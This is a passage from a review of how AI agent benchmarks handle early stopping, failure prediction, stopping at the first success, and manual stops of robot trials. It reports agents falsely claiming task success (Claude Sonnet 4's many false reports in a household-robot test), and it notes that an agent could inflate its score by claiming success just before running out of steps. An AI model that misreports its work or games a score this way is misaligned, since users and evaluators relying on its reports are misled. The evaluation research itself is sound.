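| Threshold | Stopped as success (precision) | Stopped as failure (precision) | Steps saved | Average change in score (points) |
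|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50.0% (88.3%) | 28.9% (87.4%) | 63.4% | 4.1 |
| 0.85 | 42.1% (90.9%) | 24.2% (90.8%) | 51.8% | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 35.7% (92.1%) | 20.5% (93.9%) | 42.7% | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 20.4% (93.9%) | 14.4% (96.7%) | 26.0% | 1.1 |
| 0.97 | 10.0% (93.5%) | 10.4% (98.3%) | 16.6% | 0.6 |

At the 0.95 threshold that Shi and colleagues recommend for this benchmark, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs and predicted their results with 95% accuracy. This saved 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens. Stopping a run predicted to fail saved about twice as many steps, on average, as stopping one predicted to succeed. Stopping the 14.4% of runs predicted to fail saved 15.4% of the steps that all runs would have taken without early stopping, while stopping the 20.4% predicted to succeed saved 10.6%.

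On Toolathlon, a threshold of 0.90 saved 23% of steps and 44% of input tokens. In two stricter tests on TerminalBench, Shi and colleagues removed from training every run that used the same model as the tested agent, then, separately, every run that used the same harness. Their recommended thresholds saved 25% of steps in the first test and 18% in the second.

Stopping runs early changed the order of the agents only slightly. The rank correlation between the early-stopped and full results, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.991 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.994 on Toolathlon. On TerminalBench it was 0.959 with the model left out and 0.994 with the harness left out. Between 59% and 81% of agents kept their exact rank.

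The changes in score are small partly because of how Shi and colleagues chose the thresholds. For each benchmark, they recommend the lowest threshold that kept the average change to about two points, and they chose it using the same runs they report results on. A team that has to set a threshold before testing a new agent may do worse.

### How wrong verdicts move the score

A false success adds one to the number of recorded successes, and a false failure takes one away. Correct predictions leave the score unchanged. Let a be the share of all runs stopped as successes and b the share stopped as failures, with precisions Pₐ and P_b. Then

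score shift = a(1 − Pₐ) − b(1 − P_b).

At the 0.95 threshold on SWE-bench Verified, false successes make up 1.24% of all runs (0.204 × 0.061) and false failures make up 0.48% (0.144 × 0.033). The difference of about +0.8 percentage points matches the average that Shi and colleagues measured across the 16 agents. At these rates, one pass over 500 tasks would produce about six false successes and two false failures.

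If the software stops runs only when it predicts failure, a is zero and errors can only lower the score. Shi and colleagues used the failure classifier alone to rank agents on the other two benchmarks. The formula gives a shift of −0.9 points for Toolathlon and −2.0 for TerminalBench with the model left out, which matches their measurements.

A small shift in the score can hide many wrong verdicts, because false successes and false failures cancel out. At the 0.75 threshold on SWE-bench Verified, 5.9% of runs are false successes and 3.6% are false failures, so the score rises by only about 2.2 points even though almost one run in ten has the wrong verdict. These errors matter to anyone who uses the results to find out which tasks an agent fails. Comparisons between agents can also mislead when the score shifts more for one agent than for another. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for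 frequent tests during development, and full runs for scores that people will publish and cite.

### Why failure is often easier to predict

On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped more runs as successes than as failures at its recommended threshold. On Toolathlon, at a threshold of 0.90, it stopped 27.6% of runs as failures, with 96.6% precision, and none as successes. On TerminalBench, with the model left out, it stopped 19.3% of runs as failures and 1.6% as successes.

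Shi and colleagues do not identify the cause of the difference. The lack of reference solutions on these two benchmarks probably explains little of it. When they removed the reference-solution features on SWE-bench Verified, the share of runs stopped fell only from 34.8% to 32.1%, and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.9%.

A more likely explanation is that evidence of success comes later on some tasks. One edit can fix a software bug, and *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) found that agents often go on testing for many steps after they have a correct patch. A task that requires a series of tool calls may not be complete until the last call, although one early mistake can ruin it.

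Base rates can add to the difference. Suppose 80% of runs on a benchmark fail. Before any evidence, the odds are 4 to 1 for failure and 1 to 4 for success. Predicting either result with 90% confidence requires odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 2.25 to predict failure and by 36 to predict success.

The TerminalBench tests also show that prediction suffers more from an unfamiliar harness than from an unfamiliar model. At the same threshold of 0.85, the success classifier had 81.8% precision and saved 35.4% of steps when the agent's model was left out of training, compared with 69.0% and 17.7% when the harness was left out. Many behavioural features count actions such as file views, edits and test runs, and the harness determines which tools the agent has and how its steps are recorded. Most of that structure stays the same when a new model runs in a familiar harness.

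The change harmed the failure classifier less. With the harness left out, it stopped 11.2% of runs instead of 26.8%, and its precision was slightly higher, at 91.8% instead of 88.0%. Saving less on an unfamiliar agent is fairly harmless. The success classifier was overconfident, because its precision was below the 85% minimum that a threshold of 0.85 should produce.

### Using the model's own judgment

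An evaluator can also ask the agent's model to predict whether it will finish. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded complete runs by five models on puzzles, web searches, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own run up to a given step. The model had to estimate how much more of its budget it would need, or predict that it could no longer complete the task. Stopping runs when the model predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Those lost points are false failures in the score-shift formula.

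The savings count only the tokens in failed runs, so they are a smaller share of the tokens used across all runs. They also leave out the tokens used to question the model. Lin and colleagues kept the questions from adding to the task's token use by replaying recorded runs, but in live use the model would have to answer at every step.

Models were usually too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, they underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On failed runs, models mostly still rated the task feasible after using 60% of the budget, and warned of failure only in the last 20%. Such late warnings are hard to reconcile with savings of 28% or more, unless some models gave up much earlier than others. Models did vary widely in their ability to detect failure. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed failures and false alarms,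 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.9 on the puzzles, but it and two other models scored zero on web searches.

Another possible signal is the probability the language model assigned to each token it wrote. Low probabilities suggest uncertainty. Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSTOP*, used this signal to save battery power on laptops that run agents locally. The inputs to their classifiers are the ten least likely tokens in each step of a run, the length of the output and how much of the step repeats the one before. They trained a separate classifier for each combination of agent, type of task and step.

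These signals predict a run's result only weakly. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AgentStop reached 0.6 to 0.7 with models of 30 billion parameters, but was no better than guessing with a model of 1.7 billion. With the larger models, it still cut the energy wasted on failed runs by 15% to 20%, while reducing what Pham and colleagues call task utility by less than 5%.

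That 5% is a share of the successes, so its effect on the score depends on how often the agent succeeds. The coding agent solved 18.8% of SWE-bench Verified, so losing one success in twenty would lower its score by about 0.9 percentage points. On a set of research questions that the agent answered correctly 62% of the time, the same loss would lower the score by 3.1 points. Stopping runs too eagerly can also increase waste, because the energy already used on a run that would have succeeded then produces nothing.

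*EET* (2026) reports a better tradeoff between cost and success. It uses experience from past runs to stop agents early when they are fixing software bugs. This reduced costs by 19% to 55% across three agents and lowered the resolution rate by at most 0.2%, although it found an opportunity to stop on only 11% of tasks on average. Such a system can lose fewer successes if it stops an agent that already has a good patch, because the benchmark can still test the patch instead of relying on a prediction.

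### Predicting the run or the task

A forecast can be accurate without using any information about the current run. If agents nearly always solve one task and nearly always fail another, a program that reads only the task's name will usually be right.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the early part of a run adds to a prediction based on task difficulty. It used 147,002 runs by coding agents, including repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. To measure how well task difficulty alone predicts results, the researchers predicted each result from how often the agent solved that task on its other attempts. The AUC was 0.97 across all tasks but 0.5 between attempts at the same task, because every attempt at a task received the same prediction.

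They then trained classifiers on the first 20,000 tokens of each run. In the main dataset, counts of the agent's actions gave an AUC of 0.61 across tasks but only about 0.50 between attempts at the same task. A small language model that they trained specifically to separate successes from failures on the same task also scored 0.50. By 20,000 tokens, 88% of the runs had executed a test and 33% had made an edit, so the classifiers had plenty of activity to analyse. The AUC for attempts at the same task rose to 0.56 at 60,000 tokens, when only 23% of runs were still going.

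Srinivasan and colleagues say that *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. That study covered several benchmarks and included monitoring systems that other researchers had already published.

Unlike these classifiers, EarlyEval can wait until late in the run, draw on other agents' attempts at the same tasks, and, on SWE-bench Verified, compare the agent's work with the correct solution. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only on code repositories that their classifiers had not seen. The comparison with the correct solution may add little, however. At the end of a run, the overlap between the agent's edits and the correct patch predicted success with an AUC of only 0.62 among attempts at the same task.

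EarlyEval's published results do not show how much of its accuracy comes from task difficulty. Removing the task text barely changed the results, but the classifiers could still recognise a task from its repository, the size of its correct patch or the output of its programs. Shi and colleagues could run the same comparison on TerminalBench and Toolathlon, where they have several attempts per task.

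*Divergent Paths* (2026) gives some evidence of how well prediction works on tasks a classifier has not seen. It used a single estimate of the chance of success and stopped a run when that estimate rose above 0.9 or fell below 0.1. On Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, it stopped 45% of runs and judged 84% of those correctly. On BFCLv3, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, it stopped 37% and judged 90% of those correctly. Wrong verdicts therefore affected about 7% of all runs on Tau2-Bench and 4% on BFCLv3, compared with 1.7% for EarlyEval on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmarks and methods also differ, so unfamiliar tasks may explain only part of the gap.

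On AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical cases, the same method was about as accurate as guessing. At a threshold of 0.8, the software stopped only 25% of runs there, compared with 69% and 56% on the other two benchmarks, which the paper counts as a success. But if only about half of those stops were correct, roughly one in eight of all AgentClinic runs got the wrong verdict.

### When accuracy is not enough

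Some systems use a predicted failure to start the task again. Jain and Vedam show why a monitor's accuracy cannot settle whether this helps. Let q be the chance that the current run would succeed if it continued, and p the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor stops a share τ of the runs that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed. The change in the success rate is

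G = (1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p).

If half of all runs would succeed (q = 0.5), a monitor that stops 90% of the runs that would fail (τ = 0.9) and 10% of those that would succeed (φ = 0.1) is 90% accurate. When each stopped run is replaced by a fresh attempt with an 80% chance of success (p = 0.8), the overall success rate rises by 35 percentage points. If fresh attempts never succeed (p = 0), it falls by 5 points. An evaluator who records stopped runs as failures sees the same 5-point drop, which equals qφ, the share of all runs that are falsely recorded as failures.

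In practice, restarting has mostly done badly. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a shared token budget, stopped some at 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another attempt at the same task. Continuing the original run was better in 216 of the 224 versions they tried. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, one agent solved 28.7% of tasks when its runs continued and 20.7% when they restarted the runs that the classifier rated below the median.

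### An agent unlike the earlier ones

Classifiers trained on past agents may also misjudge a new agent that recovers from situations where earlier agents failed. At the 0.95 threshold on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 14.4% of runs as failures, and 3.3% of those stopped runs would have succeeded. If a new agent reached the same situations equally often but recovered from a third of them, false failures would lower its score by 4.8 percentage points instead of 0.48.

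Jain and Vedam showed how badly a stopping rule can transfer between models. They allowed 30 model calls per task and looked for the best point to abandon an unsuccessful attempt and start again. For GPT-5.6 Luna, restarting after 16 calls raised the success rate on seven tasks from 82.9% to 85.1%, a gain that came from a single failed run. The same rule lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its successes came after call 16. The rule was a fixed cutoff, not a learned classifier, but it failed for the reason given in the objection, that the second model worked at a different pace.

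Interventions based on richer signals have a similar problem, because the same policy may help one agent and harm another. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that the effect of intervening in a run depends more on the agent than on the accuracy of the prediction. Pham and colleagues also say it is unclear how well AgentStop would work with agents that plan or reason differently.

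The best evidence against the objection is that EarlyEval changed scores by only one or two points on average for agents that were not in its training data. But those agents came from the same pool as the training agents, and often from the same model families. Shi and colleagues did not train on older agents and test on a later generation, which would better match how developers would use the system. The strongest agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified also fell slightly even though the average rose, which is a warning sign.

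Shi and colleagues suggest retraining the classifiers as a benchmark accumulates runs. Retraining can correct the error only if evaluators let enough of the new agents' runs finish. Training on the software's own predictions for stopped runs would reinforce the error.

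## Should a run stop as soon as the task is solved?

Shi and colleagues' path-bug run lasted 45 steps. Stopping it at step 23, right after the agent's only source edit, would have given the right verdict, but only because the agent didn't change the correct line afterward. If it had rewritten that line incorrectly at step 40, the final patch would have been broken even though the agent had already solved the task.

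A score can count all runs that solved the task at some point, or only those that delivered a solution at the end. The first score equals the second plus the share of runs that reached a passing state but did not end in one. A harness that runs the benchmark's tests after each edit and stops at the first pass measures the first score. Shi and colleagues trained EarlyEval's classifiers on the runs' final results, so EarlyEval is meant to estimate the second.

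### How long agents go on after a correct fix

Cim and colleagues measured when the fix first appears. They placed a small program between the agent and the model to save the current patch after every step. After each run, they ran the official tests on each distinct patch. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement did not change its behaviour. They did this for five models on three versions of SWE-bench, with one run per task.

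Agents often solved the task with their first edit and then kept working. Among runs that reached a correct patch, the first edit passed in 82% of Qwen3-Coder's runs on SWE-bench Verified, but in only 38% of Seed-OSS's runs on the harder SWE-bench Pro. After reaching a correct patch, successful runs on SWE-bench Verified continued for a median of 6 more steps with GPT-6 Luna, 10 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 57 with Laguna-XS.2.

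The table covers the two models that Cim and colleagues studied most closely. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The last column is the delivered score divided by the share of correct patches that survived to the end.

| Model and benchmark | Delivered | Steps after the first correct patch (median, solved runs) | Correct patches lost for good | Solved at some point |
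|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 43.8% | 35% | 1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 22.3% | 37% | 8% | 24.2% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 56.0% | 60% | 5% | 58.9% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48.0% | 54% | 8% | 52.2% |

Stopping at the first correct patch would save 35% to 60% of the steps in a typical solved run. It would save nothing in runs that never reach a correct patch, and Qwen3-Coder failed more than half of its tasks. If the medians are close to the averages, stopping early would save about 13% of the steps across all its runs on SWE-bench Verified. It would save a somewhat larger share of the tokens, because the conversation that the model rereads at each step grew by 30% between the first correct patch and the end of the run.

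Some of these extra steps are useful. Agents spent 48% to 63% of them on checks such as running tests, and another 15% to 29% on looking through the code. An agent cannot see the benchmark's tests, so it needs some other evidence that its patch works before it submits. The evaluator has those tests and could use them to check each new patch during the run. This would take fairly little compute, since agents produced only 1.3 to 3.6 distinct patches on average up to the first correct one.

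### When later work destroys the fix

Stopping at the first correct patch gives undeserved credit to an agent that would have gone on to break it. In the table, this adds 0.4 percentage points to Qwen3-Coder's score on SWE-bench Verified and about 4 points to Laguna's on SWE-bench Multilingual. Laguna's lead over Qwen3-Coder on the multilingual tasks would grow from 25.7 to 28.0 points.

Agents also broke many correct patches and later repaired them. This happened in 31% of the runs in which Laguna reached a correct patch on the multilingual tasks. These agents apparently could not identify the correct version. A harness that stops at the first passing patch selects it for them, much as McFadyen and colleagues did when they credited a run if any of its many submissions was correct. The harness also tests every intermediate patch, which gives the agent more chances to pass a weak test by luck.

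In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fixes that agents had made and then lost. They compared agents' edits with the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers had adopted, in 914 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified where the agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. In 97 of these runs, the agent made an edit that overlapped substantially with the reference patch, then overwrote or damaged that edit. Five of the lost edits were identical to the reference patch, and all five passed when the researchers submitted them to the benchmark. Another 25 were nearly identical.

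Five confirmed losses is a small number, given that the 914 failures came from about 3,500 runs. But comparing a patch with the reference patch cannot confirm a correct fix that is written differently. Cim and colleagues ran tests on the patches, so their estimate that 1% to 8% of correct patches are lost is better.

Kim and colleagues also report a much larger figure, classing 39.7% of the 914 failures as "coherence collapse", in which an agent reaches the right code and then loses its progress. In most of these runs, the agent made at least three edits to the right file and kept none of them. Those edits may never have been correct, so the 39.7% does not measure how many of the failed runs had solved the task at some point.

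A lower step limit would probably not prevent the losses, because Kim and colleagues found that agents damaged near-correct patches about as often in short runs as in long ones. They suggest that the harness should save any edit that passes the project's existing tests. Users could do this too, so a fix recovered this way would count as delivered. However, they did not run agents with this safeguard. They found the five patches by using the reference solution, and a project's existing tests often pass even before the bug is fixed.

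### Reaching a place without stopping there

Robotics researchers faced the same choice earlier in navigation tests, where a simulated robot has to find an object or follow directions to a place. Some evaluators ended the run as a success once the robot came close enough. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended against this because a robot can stumble on the goal without recognising it. It proposed that the robot must signal when it is done, and that the evaluator should judge its position then, "not at some favorable preceding time".

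Many navigation researchers now report both a success rate and an oracle success rate. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines the success rate as the share of runs that stop within a set distance of the goal, typically 3 metres, and the oracle success rate as the share that come within that distance at any step.

The gap between them can be much larger than in coding. *StopWatch* (2026) tested an agent on kinds of object it had not been trained to find. The agent came within 0.25 metres of the object in 76% of runs but succeeded in only 52%, often because it walked past the object. Success rose to 89% when the researchers told the agent before each action whether the object was in view and how far away it was, so the agent could search well enough but had trouble recognising the object when it got there.

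The two scores can also favour different designs. When *C²Nav* (2026) removed one component of its navigation system, the share of runs that reached the goal area rose from 41% to 43%, but the success rate fell from 31% to 26%. Neither difference is conclusive with only 100 runs, but a developer who looked only at how many runs reached the goal area might have dropped a useful component.

Ending a run on arrival corrects only some bad stopping decisions. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), perfect stopping decisions would have raised success from 53.6% to 72.5%, but only about 9% of runs came within 3 metres of the goal and then failed. The rest of the gain probably comes from runs that the agent ended too soon, which a harness that ends runs on arrival would not fix. Agents made a similar mistake in many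 BABA-Bench runs, where they declared unfinished cases complete.

An action limit can also stop an agent at the goal by accident. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) reports that 26 of 50 navigation runs ended close enough to the goal to count as successes, a rate of 52%. Eight of those runs ended there only because the agent had used up its actions. If success also required a stop that the harness accepted, the rate would fall to 36%.

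### Finishing a task without reporting it

An agent can also complete a task, leave it complete and never report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that scores this separately. Its 1,000 tasks take place in simulated houses and range from pointing out an object to moving one between containers. The agent sees only what its camera shows and gets no signal of whether an action worked. It must end the run with a report, such as "success" or "fail", or "on" or "off" if the task is to check an appliance.

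Chen and colleagues give each run two scores. W is 1 if the required condition holds when the run ends. B is 1 if that condition holds and the agent has also reported it correctly. An agent that runs out of steps before reporting gets a B of 0, even if the condition holds.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same W, at 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL met the goal in 399 runs and never reported it in 201 of them. After meeting the goal, it mostly kept moving around. Chen and colleagues also tried telling InternVL each time its path was blocked. It then hit far fewer obstacles but failed to report about as often as before. The agents that did report correctly usually did so within two steps of meeting the goal, much sooner than coding agents submit a correct patch.

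Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem. It submitted a report in 923 runs, and 699 of those reports were false. In 88% of its false claims of success, it had made no measurable progress on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted 816 reports, of which 246 were false. W and B don't measure this difference, because a false claim of success and an honest admission of failure both score 0. The small gap between Claude Sonnet 4's W (25.2%) and B (21.1%) is therefore not evidence of good judgment.

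Chen and colleagues also recalculated B for ten models as if every run had ended with a report of success. InternVL's score rose from 17.4% to 29.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 18.9% to 28.9%, while the other eight models' scores fell. The drops come entirely from the appliance checks, where "success" is never a valid answer. On all other tasks, an automatic claim of success cannot lower B, so an agent could raise its B on them by claiming success whenever it was about to run out of steps. B therefore needs to appear alongside the rate of false reports.

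Part of the gap between W and B reflects the required format. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small robotics model, had a W of 94.4% on the appliance checks and a B of 0, because it always answered "success" or "fail" instead of naming the appliance's state. The wording of the instructions mattered less. The instructions warned agents not to claim success on appearances alone, which could have discouraged reporting. But when Chen and colleagues retested 20 open-weight models without the warnings, B changed by at most 4.8 points in any of them.

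### How benchmarks write the rule

*γ-Scape* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 220 household tasks for a simulated robot, such as putting a stapler in a drawer and closing the drawer. The software checks the task's conditions after each action and ends the run as a success once they hold. An evaluator can require them to hold after several actions in a row, but the default is one.

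The conditions themselves rule out a momentary success. When a task requires secure placement, the robot must let go of the object, such as a stapler, and the object must then stay almost still for half a second.

Zhang and colleagues also specify what happens in less straightforward endings:

- If the robot violates a condition that it cannot undo, the run is a failure, even if the success conditions hold at the same moment.
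- If the robot succeeds on the same action that uses up its limit, the run is a success.
- If the agent declares itself finished before the conditions hold, the run is a failure.
- If the simulator or the checking software breaks, the run is void and the evaluator repeats it.

In one failed run, the robot dropped a puzzle while carrying it to a bookcase. While trying to recover, it tipped until its wheels no longer supported it, which ended the run with more than 80% of its actions unused. It kept a progress score of 0.465 for having picked up the puzzle. The benchmark's progress score therefore counts what the robot achieved, even if the robot later undid it.

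The best system completed 21.8% of the tasks, counting the best of three attempts at each. This figure does not measure whether the robot would have recognised that it had finished. Zhang and colleagues turn off the automatic stop when they collect demonstrations for training robots. The robot can then release the object and back away, and the task must still be complete afterwards.

Other benchmarks let the agent decide when to stop. SWE-bench scores the final patch, and Chen and colleagues list the household benchmarks ALFRED and EmbodiedBench among those that give the agent a stop action. A wrong decision to stop lowers the overall success score, but that score does not show whether the agent failed to do the task or failed to recognise that it was done.

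### Which score to use

Stopping at the first success makes sense when an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can find a solution at all. The score then depends less on how the agent announces that it has finished or how much its harness encourages it to check its work. This is especially useful in tests of dangerous abilities, because an agent that breaks into a computer system has still done so even if it fails to notice. Stopping at the first success matters less in capture-the-flag exercises, since an agent that finds the flag can usually recognise it.

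People who use agents for ordinary work need the delivered score, because they don't have the benchmark's hidden tests and they receive the agent's last patch even if an earlier one was better. They also pay for every step the agent takes after the fix. A false claim of success harms them more than these extra steps, because they may rely on the work before they discover the mistake.

The delivered score does not show developers whether an agent needs to get better at finding fixes or at keeping them. Cim and colleagues' method provides both scores from the same runs, but it saves no money on running the agent because every run continues to the end. A cheaper option is to let a random sample of runs finish and stop the rest at their first success. The evaluator can then estimate the delivered score by multiplying the share of all runs that solved the task at some point by the share of correct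 patches that survived in the sample. For Laguna on the multilingual tasks, the estimate would be 52.2% × 0.92, or 48.0%. The sample has to come from the agent under test, since the share that survived ranged from 92% to 99% across the models and benchmarks that Cim and colleagues studied.

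## What does a person judge when stopping a run by hand?

Someone who stops a run by hand and records a failure is claiming that the run would not have succeeded if it had continued. Stopping it removes the most direct way to check that claim. Robot trials offer many documented examples, because an operator usually has to stand by to reset the objects and prevent damage.

In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), which tested robots on tasks such as washing a plate and folding a sweater, a trial ended automatically if the robot entered a fault state or ran out of time. The operator ended it if the robot seemed about to cause damage or the task looked complete. The researchers acknowledge that these criteria are partly subjective and released video of every trial.

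### Stuck or only slow

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) compared four policies (trained models that control robots) by giving a low-cost robot arm 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket. With one policy, SmolVLA, the arm never moved in 94 of 200 trials. It took more than 16 seconds to start in one in ten of the other 106.

At 16 seconds, the arm was still motionless in about 105 trials, and it later moved in about 11 of them. An operator who called it stuck would have been wrong about one time in ten. An operator who recorded a failure would have been wrong less often, because an arm that did start moving would probably have run out of time. Only 14 seconds remained, and human demonstrations of the task took 17 seconds on average.

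Evaluators often handle slow runs by setting a generous time limit. *Universal Manipulation Interface* usually allowed three to five times the median duration of the task. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allowed about three times the median length of a successful run. *SiMDex* (2026) instead has a "stall allowance" for a robot that keeps moving but repeats the same approach or advances very slowly. The robot gets roughly two more minutes, and if nothing changes, the trial ends and the robot keeps credit for its progress so far. The evaluator can then watch whether the robot improves instead of guessing whether it will, but someone still has to decide when the two minutes begin.

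*GenPA* (2026) reports that its 50-second limit never interrupted a robot that was still progressing towards completion. Other evaluators could usefully report whether their limits did, but this requires the same judgment as stopping a run by hand, since a stalled robot may start making progress again.

Waiting can also be the right behavior. A robot guiding a person along a route should wait if the person falls behind, so *LeadVLA* (2026) pauses its stall timer when waiting is expected.

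### Whether an error is final

*DeCoNav-Act* (2026), a benchmark for teams of robots, ends a run for an error only if the task's rules define that error as unrecoverable. Robots may retry a grasp, make a new plan or edit their program. If one robot fails, its teammate continues unless it depended on the failed robot's work. The operator has much less to judge because the fatal errors are listed beforehand.

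*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts retries instead. It divides each task into stages worth a set number of points, and the robot loses half a point for each retry. To save testing time, the run ends if a stage's score falls below zero or if more than four retries in a row fail. In the drawer-opening task, reaching the drawer is worth 2 points, so the run ends on the fifth retry, while moving the arm back to its starting position is worth 1 point, so the run ends on the third. The number of retries therefore depends on the stage's point value, which has little to do with whether the next attempt would work.

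People who watch for errors also tend to step in early. Ankile and colleagues had an operator take over when a robot went wrong, so they could train it on the corrections. They measured the robot's success in separate trials without help, partly because operators correct a robot before its mistake becomes irreversible. Some corrected runs would therefore have succeeded anyway, so counting every correction as a failure would overstate the failure rate. Ankile and colleagues don't estimate by how much. In the trials without help, they counted a stop before the time limit as a failure only if the operator recorded that the robot could no longer recover.

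Another option is to let the agent decide when to stop. In the robot tasks of *ICLWorld* (2026), an agent can give up, and GPT-6 Astra ended 76% of its failed runs this way. In one of them, a block did not settle into its slot, and the agent gave up after repeatedly trying to grasp it again. The step limit ended at most 4% of any model's failed runs. An agent may give up too soon, but it is fair for the score to reflect that because it is a fault in the agent.

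### When the rest looks like a formality

Operators stop successful runs too. Cowling's operator ended each trial as soon as the ball landed in the basket, which was safe because the task required nothing more.

Stopping a run by hand is riskier when some of the task remains. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, then hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of the three researchers watching called this a failure, and one called it a success. If an operator had stopped the trial once the ice was in the sink, nobody would have seen the robot tip the cup over.

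Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed success criteria before testing, for example that the robot must put the cup back without tipping it over. They suggest that the person who designed the behaviour should write the criteria and someone else should apply them, because this makes gaps in the wording easier to notice.

Criteria like these often cover the last few seconds of a task. In one of Ankile and colleagues' tasks, a robot that has placed a nut fully on a peg has not succeeded until it lets go and the nut stays in place. *DeCoNav-Act* can record a goal as complete and later withdraw that record if another action undoes the goal. In Yakefu and colleagues' drawer task, by contrast, the robot can succeed once the drawer is open, without returning its arm to the starting position.

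### Stopping for safety

In *Rho* (2026), the operator stops a trial if further movement could damage the robot or nearby objects. The trial counts as a failure if the policy caused the problem. If an unrelated camera, communication or hardware fault spoils the trial before the policy has done anything meaningful, the operator resets and repeats it. *RoboDojo* (2026) also allows manual stops for unsafe behaviour, but leaves scoring to three people who watch the video without knowing which policy they are judging.

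An operator who stops a run for safety is judging that the robot would otherwise have caused damage. Cautious operators will sometimes be wrong, which lowers the robot's score, but it would be unreasonable to ask them to wait for a collision. Scoring the stopped run as a failure is easier to defend if the written rules count dangerous behaviour as a failure in itself, because then it doesn't matter whether the robot would have recovered. The same applies to a software agent that is about to delete files it was told to keep.

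Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, screen out some dangerous policies before the scored trials. A specially trained evaluator who can intervene quickly tries each new policy first, and only policies that pass join the pool that other evaluators test.

### When help changes the test

Ankile and colleagues' results show how much an operator's help can matter. In the last round of data collection for one training method, the robot completed all 100 attempts to fit a rope into two clips with an operator ready to take over. The operator controlled it for about 35% of the recorded time. Without help, none of the six versions of the policy trained with that method completed more than 9 of 50 attempts. The starting positions differed between the two sets of attempts, but the gap is so large that help must account for most of it.

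Smaller forms of help are easier to overlook. For example, when an operator cancels a hung command in Inspect, the agent no longer has to realise that the command would never finish.

*Rho* and *SiMDex* forbid corrective help during scored trials. Researchers who allow help can at least record it. Zhang and colleagues label their robot demonstrations with what controlled the robot and whether it had help. They also keep separate records of whether the task succeeded and whether they finished collecting the data.

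To measure what the help achieved, researchers can continue the same run with and without it. *MASIF* (2026) does this for systems in which several AI agents work together. The researchers find a flawed step and continue the run from there twice, once with the step corrected and once with it unchanged. Among runs that originally failed, let R_fix be the share that succeed after the correction and R_same the share that succeed without it. The correction's effect is

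ΔR = R_fix − R_same.

If 40% of failed runs succeed after a correction and 15% succeed when continued from the same point without one, the correction accounts for 25 percentage points. In four of the seven systems tested, correcting the step rescued substantially more runs than continuing without a correction. The success rate without a correction, R_same, also matters for manual stops. If it is above zero, a run that failed once might succeed on a second try from the same point, so even someone who has seen a run fail can only judge how likely it was to fail.

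An evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do alone should usually count helped runs as failures and report them separately. People mostly help runs that are going badly, so leaving these runs out would inflate the score, much as leaving out cut-off runs does. Some helped runs might have succeeded without help, so counting them all as failures may make the score slightly too low.

### How bias enters

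Suppose two equally capable agents each reach an apparently hopeless state in 20 of 100 runs, and would recover in 5 of them if left running. If an operator stops all 20 of the first agent's runs but lets the second agent's continue, the second agent scores 5 percentage points higher, even though each decision could look reasonable on its own.

Yakefu and colleagues measured a related bias by comparing three kinds of testers on two tasks: people who had collected the robot's training demonstrations, newcomers who had only read the instructions, and developers who wanted their own model to do well. The developers recorded higher success rates. They had noticed where the robot tended to succeed and placed the objects there, in a way that looked random. Wanting a good result can therefore affect a robot's score, but the effect here came from how testers set up the trials, not from when they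 stopped them.

Hiding a model's identity doesn't remove every bias. Atreya and colleagues' evaluators compared pairs of policies without knowing which was which, and let each run until it finished or reached a fixed time limit. In 11% of comparisons, the policy they preferred had not received the higher progress score. Often they had scored both equally but preferred the one that moved more quickly or confidently. If these evaluators had also decided when to stop each run, they might have given up sooner on a hesitant robot.

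Cowling's operator knew which model was running. Cowling later checked all 1,340 verdicts against recordings and corrected 27, changing 16 successes to failures and six failures to successes. Ten of the 27 corrections fixed results entered in the wrong row and did not change the totals, so the net loss of ten successes came from the other 17. Those 17 errors therefore tended to overcount successes, but the audit can't show whether knowing the model caused this, because there was no blinded operator for comparison.

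| Possible bias | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Wanting a good result | Yakefu and colleagues measured it for object placement; the effect on stopping is an inference |
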